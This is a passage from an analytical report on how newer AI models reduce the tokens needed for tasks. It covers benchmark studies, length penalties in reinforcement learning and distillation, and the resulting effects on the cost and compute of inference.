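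AISI's results support a steep rise in tokens with task length. For each of 211 programming tasks and 78 hacking challenges, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model used to solve it with the time a skilled human would need. Tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long took about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, and its rough illustration (thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's) would imply an even steeper rise. The method could also exaggerate the steepness, because more models solve the short tasks, and the lowest of many token counts tends to be lower than the lowest of a few.

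McFadyen and colleagues' factors of 1.3 to 2.5 on shared tasks show the small shift to the left. They also measured where each model's curve starts, defined as the budget at which the model first solves more than 5% of tasks. Newer models tended to start earlier on all six benchmarks. The rank correlations with release date ranged from −0.33 to −0.47, where −1 would mean that every newer model started earlier than every older one. This is weak evidence by itself, because six models in random order would show a correlation of at least 0.47 in either direction about a quarter of the time.

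The strongest evidence for the extension comes from AISI's measurements of time horizons in hacking. AISI defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best current models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend AISI fitted to the past year's leading models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months, although the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

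AISI found that progress looked faster at a budget of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A drop in the number of tokens needed for the same score can't easily explain this. If each new model did what its predecessor did with, say, half the tokens, the effect would be the same as doubling the predecessor's budget. Doubling a budget helps less once scores have begun to level off, so progress would look slower at 50 million tokens, or at best equally fast. Newer models must therefore have kept improving at budgets where older ones had begun to level off.

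However, even the best models seem to have left the steep part before 50 million tokens. When their budget rose 20-fold, their horizon rose only 7-fold, but on Greenblatt's steep part it should have risen about 20-fold.

Other results on hard agent tasks were similar. On FrontierMath, the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier than those of the models that followed them. On the hacking challenges, newer models gained more points from each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between this gain and release date was 0.94 on those challenges and 0.60 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath. According to McFadyen and colleagues, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested models on multi-step cyberattacks and found that differences between leading models are often clearer at high token budgets.

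The description fits other benchmarks less well. The correlation between release date and gain per tenfold increase was only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, newer models reached about the same scores with fewer tokens, which is close to a pure shift to the left. On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models solved more questions but did not clearly use fewer tokens on the ones they solved.

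During a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested something similar using public results on several benchmarks, grouping models by the half-year of their release. Scores at any given number of tokens rose over time, and the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew. A test of reasoning over long documents was the main exception. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent change in the slope of the curves. This can be consistent with the steeper curves on the hacking challenges, because Ruiloba Portilla measured the gain per additional token, while McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a newer model gains 40 points over 100,000 tokens and an older one gained 20 points over 50,000, the gain per token is identical, although the newer model kept improving over twice as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla's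 result is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's description, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled test because the mix of models and settings differs between half-years.

Part of the apparent extension may come from giving every model a single long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues also calculated scores with the same budget split among ten separate attempts, counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, and older models tended to benefit more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. An older model that stops improving after a few million tokens can therefore recover some of the difference by starting again, but only where something, such as a program's automatic tests, can pick out the correct attempt. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget raised the average score by less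 than 3 points, and GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

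## Why newer models often need fewer tokens

A newer model may need fewer tokens because it is larger, because its developer trained it to be brief, or because it makes fewer mistakes on the way to an answer. Developers seldom disclose which of these applied. OpenAI partly explained the cause in its July 2026 article on GPT-5.6, which says that training rewarded "both task success and efficiency" so that the model would take a more direct path through a task. The article doesn't give a formula or report how many tokens this saved. For most releases, outsiders have to infer the cause from where the savings appear.

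### Training with a penalty on length

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, if the reward depends only on correctness, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000.

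Adding a length term to the reward changes this. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses a typical one. If a successful attempt takes n tokens and the first N are free, then

reward = 1, if n ≤ N

reward = 1 − α ln(n / N), if n > N

A failed attempt earns nothing, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose N is 10,000 and α is 0.1 (both values are invented). A solution of 10,000 tokens earns 1, one of 20,000 earns 0.93, and one of 40,000 earns 0.86. Halving a long solution therefore adds about 0.07 to the reward, until the solution fits within N tokens. Even the 40,000-token solution earns far more than a failed attempt.

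Rewarding brevity only in successful attempts matters because, as *HMPO* (2026) warns, a simple length penalty on every answer leads models to produce short wrong ones. Penalising long correct answers too harshly can have the same effect. In the harshest setting that *ExpThink* (2026) tested, a correct but long answer received no reward, the same as a wrong one. The model learned to give very short and mostly wrong answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell to 7.92%. A penalty weaker than the recommended one raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks but made answers more than 50% longer.

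A moderate penalty on length during training can shorten a model's reasoning with little loss of accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), such a penalty cut the average reasoning on a mathematics benchmark from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, a factor of 1.4, and accuracy fell by only 1%. Accuracy tends to fall first on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty for every reasoning step sharply lowered scores on AIME, probably because hard problems need many steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to estimate a problem's difficulty from how often the model solves it and penalise length more on the easy ones.

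Training also does more than make a model stop sooner. It evidently taught the small model in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* which parts of its reasoning it could leave out. The model kept its accuracy of just over 40% while using about a third as many tokens as before. Two methods that cut the reasoning at least as much without training scored only 16.0% and 10.3%.

If a newer model uses fewer tokens because of a length penalty, the reduction should be largest on easy tasks, and scores on the hardest tasks should barely rise or even fall. But shorter reasoning alone doesn't prove that developers used a penalty. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* found that reasoning became somewhat shorter even with the penalty set to zero.

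### What reinforcement learning adds at equal tokens

Reinforcement learning can also increase token use, because it teaches models to make good use of long reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a way to separate the two effects. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point.

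Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores at several token counts on a logarithmic axis and fitted a straight line. He then used the line to estimate the reasoning model's score at the older model's token count. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
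|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The figures for MATH level 5 also imply a token reduction factor. The 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, which is about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that slope, 6 points are worth a factor of

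10^(6/19) ≈ 2

If the trend also holds at shorter lengths, the reasoning model could match the older model's score with about half the tokens. At its best setting, it used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model. The same training can therefore reduce the number of tokens needed to match an old score while greatly increasing the number people use.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI credited about half of the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning. It compared the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched off. Ord points out that even with reasoning off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the improvement credited to training came from longer output.

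Ord's result comes from one pair of early models and depends on his assumption about the starting model, although he notes that if Anthropic had improved that model first, reinforcement learning would account for even less than 6 points. A straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, but with an S-shaped curve the gain at equal tokens was still much the smaller of the two gains.

Two weeks later, Ord looked at later generations of models in *How Well Does RL Scale?* and estimated that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as using three times the tokens. OpenAI's charts showed o3 needing about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord thinks this fits GPT-5 having had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but that is a guess because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the figure, and the factor of 3 also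 reflects every other difference between the models. In its 2026 reply, Epoch AI objected that his estimate rests on a few points read from charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. It added that better training algorithms can make reinforcement learning improve models much faster.

Outsiders can't easily repeat Ord's separation on newer models, because they would need each model's scores from before and after reinforcement learning. They can still measure how much a newer model can do without written reasoning.

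### More work in each token

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports how well models answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning in a chain of thought (CoT). GPT-5.5 scored 64% on GPQA Diamond this way, and GPT-6 Astra scored 89%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 39% to 77%. A model that can answer so many questions immediately needs to write much less reasoning.

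GPT-6 Astra's 25-point gain on GPQA Diamond is far larger than the 9 points Ord found at equal tokens. But Ord tried to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, while the 25 points include the effect of everything OpenAI changed. The testers also gave GPT-6 Astra a different prompt and one attempt per question instead of eight, though they doubt that this mattered.

Some newer models may need fewer tokens because they are larger. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can work out internally some steps that a smaller model has to write down. The extra computation per token also makes the saving in computation smaller than the saving in tokens.

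Studies disagree about how model size affects reasoning length. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that more capable DeepSeek models generally used fewer reasoning tokens, and *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* observed that bigger models seemed more efficient. But *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) found large differences in wordiness that were only weakly related to size. Size may matter most among models trained in the same way, since differences in training could hide its effect elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's higher price per token suggests that it is larger than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't prove it. Size might also have contributed to Mythos Preview's 4.9-fold reduction.

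Doing more per token has had a modest effect over the longer run. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The length of tasks that models could do without written reasoning doubled about once a year, half as fast as the length of software tasks they could do with it.

If a model needs fewer tokens because it is larger, its score with reasoning switched off should also rise, and the savings should appear even on tasks that need no tools. But counting output tokens may miss some of the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about 12 points when the testers added 500 filler tokens of ascending numbers to each mathematics question. The model apparently used the extra input to compute.

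### Terser reasoning

Models can differ greatly in how many tokens they use to reach the same answer. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared closed models with open ones, whose developers publish the model files for anyone to run. In mid-2025, Nous Research tested the models on five simple knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a set of logic puzzles, running each prompt five times. Nearly all the models solved the mathematics problems, and all answered the knowledge questions. Yet open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on the knowledge questions.

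On one arithmetic-sequence problem, DeepSeek's R1-0528 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average, almost 12 times as many as the 268 used by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek's model wrote out the algebra in full sentences and kept going after it had found the answer. OpenAI's model wrote in short phrases with little formatting and checked its result much less. Both models are open, so openness can't explain the difference. Nous Research suggests that developers of closed models shorten reasoning to save money, while developers of open models may care more about benchmark scores.

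Nous Research also compared successive versions of models and found that closed models used fewer tokens over time, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more. Whether a newer model uses fewer tokens therefore seems to depend heavily on its developer's priorities. The exact ratios are rough because there were so few questions, and different tokenizers may account for a small part of them.

Asking an existing model to be brief has a limited effect. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested 31 prompts, including ones that asked for bullet points, only numbers, or Chinese. The first cuts in length barely reduced accuracy. But almost all the prompts fell on the same curve of accuracy against length, so at a given length, the style of the reasoning hardly affected accuracy. To match that accuracy with fewer tokens than the curve predicts, a model probably has to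 learn which steps to skip. If terser phrasing were the only change, a newer model would take the same steps and make the same tool calls, with fewer tokens in each.

### Recalling instead of working it out

A model that remembers an answer doesn't have to derive it or search for it. Nous Research tested this by altering well-known problems. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses between three doors, one of which hides a car. gpt-oss-120b recalled the solution to the original puzzle in a few sentences. When the testers changed the puzzle to two cars and one donkey, the model worked through the probabilities. Across the models, the standard logic puzzles took the fewest reasoning tokens and the altered ones took significantly more. Many models also got the altered puzzles wrong.

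By contrast, changing a number in two competition mathematics problems left the token counts almost the same, even though some models may have seen one of the originals in training. Recall seems to shorten solutions to famous puzzles much more than it shortens ordinary calculations.

Recall could save more tokens in agent work, where a remembered fact can replace a search and all the text it returns. The questions in BrowseComp, the benchmark behind Mythos Preview's 4.9-fold figure, are about obscure facts that a model normally has to find on the web. If recall explains part of a reduction on such a test, the newer model should also score higher with search switched off, and that part of the saving should disappear for facts newer than its training data.

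### Fewer wrong turns and shorter examples

When an agent follows a false lead, it spends tokens on it and then rereads them at every later step. Avoiding those tokens can therefore save more than cutting the same number from the final answer. In OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), one customer says the model "didn't chase bad leads" and reached the right answer with fewer tokens. However, OpenAI chose the quotation, and the guide has no count of wrong turns. GPT-6 Astra's results on coding tasks are better evidence, because its costs suggested that it took fewer steps per task.

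*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* found that models solving math problems often wasted tokens by calculating at length in words before running any code, then checking the code's arithmetic in words. The researchers inserted hints into the reasoning for 30 problems, telling the model to use code sooner and trust the result. After training on these examples, a model with 32 billion parameters used about 30% fewer tokens, while its accuracy on AIME went from 72.9% to 72.1%. The new version could also run code, which the old one couldn't, so not all of the saving came from better habits.

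The researchers then had the model attempt 820 more problems and discarded solutions that were wrong or showed either habit. Training on the remaining solutions produced a model that used about 7,000 tokens per AIME problem, half as many as another model of the same size. The researchers call the two models' performance the same, but the new model scored 76.7% and the other scored 79.5%, so part of the reduction in tokens may reflect the lower score.

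Finally, they trained a much smaller model on the larger model's solutions, a method called distillation. After further reinforcement learning, it used about half as many tokens on AIME as comparable models that reasoned only in words. But distillation shortens reasoning only if the examples are short, since a model trained on long solutions will probably write long ones too. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, so their token savings may not carry over from benchmarks to unfamiliar work.

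### Which causes can recur

The controlled tests by McFadyen and colleagues hint at which causes mattered between 2025 and 2026. Savings varied greatly between benchmarks, whereas a terser style alone should have produced similar savings on all of them. On the hacking challenges, savings were larger on hard tasks, which fits better with models taking fewer wrong turns than with a length penalty. The models had no tools on HealthBench, so the saving there must come from shorter reasoning or fewer attempts at an answer. Humanity's Last Exam depends heavily on expert knowledge, so the lack of a clear saving on it is weak evidence against recall as a major cause. These are inferences from a study that could not fully separate the effect of newer models from that of a change of developer.

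Each new model can save tokens by making fewer wrong turns than the last, as long as there are still avoidable mistakes to remove. A length term in the reward may help turn each gain in skill into shorter solutions. OpenAI says every generation since GPT-5 has aimed to handle longer tasks with fewer tokens, which would fit this pattern of repeated savings. Better recall can also save tokens with each new training run, but only on tasks that depend on knowledge. Greater model size can save tokens again only if the developer makes the next model larger still.

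Developers can also keep increasing reinforcement learning, but each tenfold increase adds more computation than the last. Ord calculates that raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the computation used in earlier training increases the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that amount. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as earlier training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Better algorithms could delay this problem.

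Most of the savings from terser writing come only once. On the apple problem, the token count fell from 3,104 to 268. Another reduction by the same proportion would leave 23 tokens, hardly enough to write down the equation. The first use of a length penalty may also bring a large drop in tokens, but tightening it later lowers accuracy unless the model has become more capable. Training on shorter solutions can be repeated only when a better teacher or better examples become available.

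Changing the harness can produce a large one-time saving in tokens without changing the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between steps and summarise long conversations. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

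## What fewer tokens mean for compute and cost

A model that needs fewer tokens than its predecessor can still cost more to use, because its price per token may be higher. The cost of a task is a sum over the different kinds of token:

cost per task = n_fresh × p_fresh + n_cached × p_cached + n_output × p_output

Here n is the number of tokens of each kind and p is the price of one token. Some providers also charge for writing to the cache, which adds a fourth term. The computation has the same form, with the computation per token, c, in place of the price:

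compute per task = n_fresh × c_fresh + n_cached × c_cached + n_output × c_output

If the mix of token types stays the same, the cost falls by a factor of R / (p_new / p_old) and the computation by a factor of R / (c_new / c_old), where R is the token reduction factor, p is the price per token and c is the computation per token. A model that needs half as many tokens but charges three times as much per token therefore costs 50% more to use.

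Computation can also rise despite the use of fewer tokens if the newer model is larger. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two arithmetic operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, only the parameters in use count. A hypothetical old model with 100 billion parameters that processes 1 million tokens does about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, while a new one with 300 billion parameters that processes 500,000 tokens does about 3 × 10¹⁷. The token reduction factor is 2, but the task takes 50% more computation. The new model would have to cut tokens more than threefold to use less computation than the old one.

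The load on a provider's machines depends on memory and data movement as well as the number of operations. Rereading cached tokens takes little new computation, but the stored results occupy memory, and the chips have to move them. Epoch AI now includes memory and communication between chips when it compares AI hardware. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

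Developers rarely publish the size of their models, so outsiders can usually work out how much a task costs but not how much computation it uses.

### Two Claude upgrades

Claude Opus 4.5's 76% saving in output tokens at medium effort was worth less in money. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5 and $15 for Sonnet 4.5, a price 67% higher. The cost of the output was therefore

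0.24 × 25 / 15 = 0.40

of what it had been. A 4.2-fold saving in tokens became a 2.5-fold saving in money. At the highest effort level, where Opus 4.5 used 48% fewer tokens, the same calculation gives 0.87, so a customer who wanted the extra 4.3 points saved only 13% on output.

The total bill could even have risen, because Opus 4.5's input price was also 67% higher, at $5 against $3. If Opus 4.5 at medium effort processed as many input tokens as Sonnet 4.5, the total fell only for customers whose output had made up more than about 53% of their bill. Much of the cost of running coding agents comes from rereading, so whether they became cheaper depended on whether Opus 4.5 also took fewer steps.

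Anthropic had also just cut the price of its Opus line by two thirds, which accounts for much of the customer's saving on output. At the old price of $75 per million output tokens, the same reduction in tokens would have left the output 20% more expensive than Sonnet 4.5's. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the computation per token fell along with the price, so it is unclear whether Anthropic saved anything too. If Opus 4.5 did five times as much computation per token as Sonnet 4.5, as the old prices would suggest, it needed more computation than Sonnet 4.5 to write an answer of the same quality.

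Claude Opus 5 reportedly used 17% fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 but cost more to run through benchmarks. Neither claim is confirmed, but both could be true if the 17% refers only to output tokens, since the cost also includes input. If output made up 40 cents of a $1 task, using 17% less of it would save about 7 cents. An 11% rise in the 60 cents spent on input would cancel that saving, which could happen if the model took a few more steps or if more of its input missed the cache. A higher price per token is probably not the reason, because Anthropic says Opus 5 performs better at the same cost. The two claims may also come from different tests.

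In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 needed 8.6 times fewer output tokens than o4-mini, but its tokens cost roughly three times as much, so Epoch AI puts the reduction in cost at only about threefold.

### The price of a fixed score

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen faster than most token reduction factors would suggest. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying its token counts by the lowest prices on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted

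log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score.

| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
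|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Best-value open models | 4.6 | 4.7 | too few |
| Best-value open models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 | 3.3 | too few |
| All open models | 1.2 | 2.7 | too few |

Each figure is the factor by which the price fell per year. The figures are imprecise. The first figure on GPQA Diamond has a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. The SWE-bench Verified estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough that the price may not have fallen.

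Gundlach and colleagues separate the contribution of better algorithms from the effects of shrinking profit margins and better hardware. They use only open models, which removes most of the effect of margins, because anyone can run an open model and competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then divide by the yearly improvement in hardware, which leaves a factor of about 3.

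The hardware adjustment is slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43, as if the cost of a given amount of computing fell 30% a year, but the source they cite reports that performance per dollar rises by about 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the result from 3.2 to about 3.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the estimate in a model of AI progress, repeats the 3.2 alongside hardware gains of 1.3. The discrepancy is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval for the 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8. More seriously, the factor of 3 holds only for the best-value models. Across all open models, the price of a GPQA Diamond score fell so little that hardware alone could explain it.

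The factor of 3 is not a token reduction factor either, because it covers every improvement that makes a given score cheaper to reach on the same hardware, including better training data, smaller models that learn from larger ones, and software that processes each token faster. A small new model that writes three times as many tokens at a tenth of the price per token would cut the cost by a factor of 3.3, but its token reduction factor would be 0.33. The estimate also follows the best-value models from any developer, so it often compares a large model with a much smaller later one.

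Epoch AI's September 2026 report *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Emberson and Roodman, has since estimated a faster fall in price of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The price of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first, a rate of about 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter after two years, or about 5-fold a year.

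Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes an example from the report in which the cost of achieving a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold. It was 30 cents per question in early 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for 0.04 cents per question. Fewer tokens can't explain most of that fall. If they explained all of it, a model that had used 7,000 tokens per question would have had to answer in about ten.

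These estimates assume that customers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. For customers who always want the best model, costs have risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some of the improvement in scores came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, best-value models improved only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the benchmark fixed.

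### Price per token and price per task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures prices across the whole market instead of following the cheapest models. The usual method in official statistics, which tracks the price of each product already on sale, shows the price of a token falling only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because providers seldom change a model's price after its release. Zhu's preferred method uses scores from 64 benchmarks to estimate how the price changes at a constant level of capability. By this measure, prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of this decline came from new models that were more capable than the old ones at similar prices.

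A 40% fall is a factor of 1.7, far below the 5 to 10 that Gundlach and colleagues found. The average model on the market probably improves in value more slowly than the cheapest one at each score, and the two studies cover different periods. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on whether the capability scale includes six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changes the ranking of models, but it lowers Zhu's highest estimate of the annual decline from 59% to 32%.

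The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in two months of 2025, and the index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. But Zhu uses list prices, and customers may pay less. Fortune (2026), citing data from the payments company Ramp, reports that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Part of that fall may reflect a move to cheaper models, since the most advanced ones lost share over the summer.

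None of these token prices measures the cost of a finished task. The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew the claim in November. In logarithms, one of the three revised series falls by 0.48 a year and the other two rise by 0.31 and 0.79, but every interval includes zero.

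Zhu's token data were too limited to support a conclusion. Zhu had one token count per model, which Artificial Analysis measured in July or August 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count. Zhu's series also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest way to reach some score, so the series can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate. Zhu concludes that calculating a price per task requires token counts from every month.

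### Compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI has also measured the value of reasoning models in training compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase an ordinary model's training compute to match the reasoning model's score. To calculate it, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of a family of models as their training compute grows. It reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divides this by the compute used to train the ordinary model:

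gain = compute the curve requires for the new score / compute used for the old model

On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o, meaning that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1's score. The reasoning training that produced o1 probably added less than 20%. The gains for other early reasoning models were mostly around 10, but Epoch AI considers anything from 1 to 100 plausible. It had few models to fit the curve with and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The curve also doesn't account for other improvements in training over the same period, which could make the estimated gain too low.

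Like the token reduction factor, the compute-equivalent gain is a horizontal gap between curves at a fixed score. But it measures training compute, and it can be large even if the new model uses far more tokens. By Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning generated roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The compute-equivalent gain for this upgrade was about 10 and, judging by Ord's data, the token reduction factor at the older model's score was perhaps 2.

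The reasoning model takes much less compute to train than a larger model would, but more each time it reasons at full length. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, so a model trained with ten times the compute would be about 3.2 times larger and do 3.2 times as much computation per token. If it wrote answers of the same length as the old model's, each would take 3.2 times as much computation, compared with 20 to 60 times for the reasoning model. On these figures, the larger model would use less compute overall once it had written more answers than the old model could write with somewhere between 15% and 50% of its training compute. This is only an illustration, since the larger model is hypothetical and the reasoning model doesn't always have to reason at full length.

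### Are inference costs a lasting burden?

Toby Ord thinks this trade-off will slow AI progress. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers have to keep paying for inference to benefit from it. They can spread the cost of training over all their customers, but inference costs recur with every use. For example, a $1 billion training run adds $1 to the cost of each task if customers run a billion tasks, and 10 cents if they run ten billion. If each task also uses $2 worth of tokens, that $2 stays the same however many tasks customers run.

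If Ord's low estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning is right, this burden is harder to avoid. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a 100-fold increase in inference raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. At his estimated rate, which Epoch AI doubts, matching that gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps and can be expensive to solve at first. It mainly replies that the expense doesn't last. Smaller models come to match larger ones, better software and chips make each token cheaper, and newer models reason more concisely. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these changes together cut the cost of a given capability 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

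Epoch AI gives some reasons why the fall in prices might slow. Models below a certain size probably can't work well as agents, however good their training. Distilled models are also brittle, so the real fall may be smaller than benchmark prices suggest.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different customers. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends in the same data. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, while the cost of using the best available model rose. A company that runs the same job every month benefits from the falling cost, while one that always wants the best model keeps paying more. A customer whose tasks become cheaper may still spend more in total by running more of them. Fortune reported in June 2026 that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

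Token reduction factors help to show how much of the falling cost comes from models using fewer tokens for the same work. McFadyen and colleagues found a factor of 1.5 over ten months on TerminalBench, or about 1.6 a year. If the cost of a fixed score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, fewer tokens would account for about 20–30% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper tokens for the rest. This is a rough estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues tested leading models while the price studies follow the cheapest. But it suggests that Epoch AI's case depends more on the price of tokens than on how many a model needs.

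The factors also suggest that Ord is right about the hardest tasks. AISI's data imply that a task twice as long takes about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The length of tasks leading models can do has been doubling about every four or five months, which is roughly the time between releases. A typical release cut token use on TerminalBench by a factor of only about 1.2. Tokens per task at the limit of what models can do would therefore rise by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 with each release.

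The cost of paying a human expert for those tasks would double over the same period, though. If token prices stay the same, the model becomes cheaper relative to the human even as its own cost rises. Redwood Research tested this by counting only tasks that a model could finish for a set fraction of the human cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. The length of tasks that models could do grew at a similar rate with these limits as without them, so rising inference costs do not explain the growth so far.

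## Whether a single large jump is a trend or an anomaly

Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for studying a single large jump, because Anthropic published token counts for both models. The comparison uses the 1,266 web-search questions of BrowseComp. In its system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic gives the model's best score as 86.9%, with 226,000 tokens per question. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% at best, with 1.11 million. The ratio is

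1,110,000 / 226,000 ≈ 4.9

This is the largest reduction that a developer has reported for a new model. If later models repeat it, token requirements will fall drastically within a year, but if it had a one-time cause, a forecaster can infer little from it about the next model.

### How firm the factor is

Because Mythos Preview also scored 3.2 points higher than Opus 4.6, it would need at least 4.9 times fewer tokens to match Opus 4.6's score of 83.7%. The factor could be much larger, because the last few points tend to take many tokens when scores are already near the maximum. If half of Mythos Preview's tokens went toward the extra 3.2 points, the factor would be 9.8.

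A plateau in Opus 4.6's curve would instead inflate the factor. Anthropic considers BrowseComp close to saturation with its search tools, so Opus 4.6 may have used most of its 1.11 million tokens to gain very little. If Opus 4.6 could reach 82% with 400,000 tokens, the published figures would show only that the factor is at least 1.8 at that score. The curve wasn't completely flat, though. Opus 4.6's system card reports that its score rose meaningfully as the limit on total tokens increased from 1 million to 10 million.

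The two models also ran under different rules, assuming that Opus 4.6's figures come from the run described in its own system card.

| Setting | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | off | on |
| Limit on total tokens | 10 million | 3 million |
| Compaction starts at | 50,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |

Anthropic switched off Opus 4.6's thinking because the model did better on BrowseComp without it, so that difference is fair if the aim is to compare each model at its best. The different token limits are a bigger problem. If Opus 4.6 used all 10 million tokens on 4% of the questions and got nearly all of them wrong, those questions would add 400,000 tokens to its average. Under Mythos Preview's limit of 3 million, they would add only 120,000. That would lower the average to 830,000 and the factor to 3.7, with almost no change in the score.

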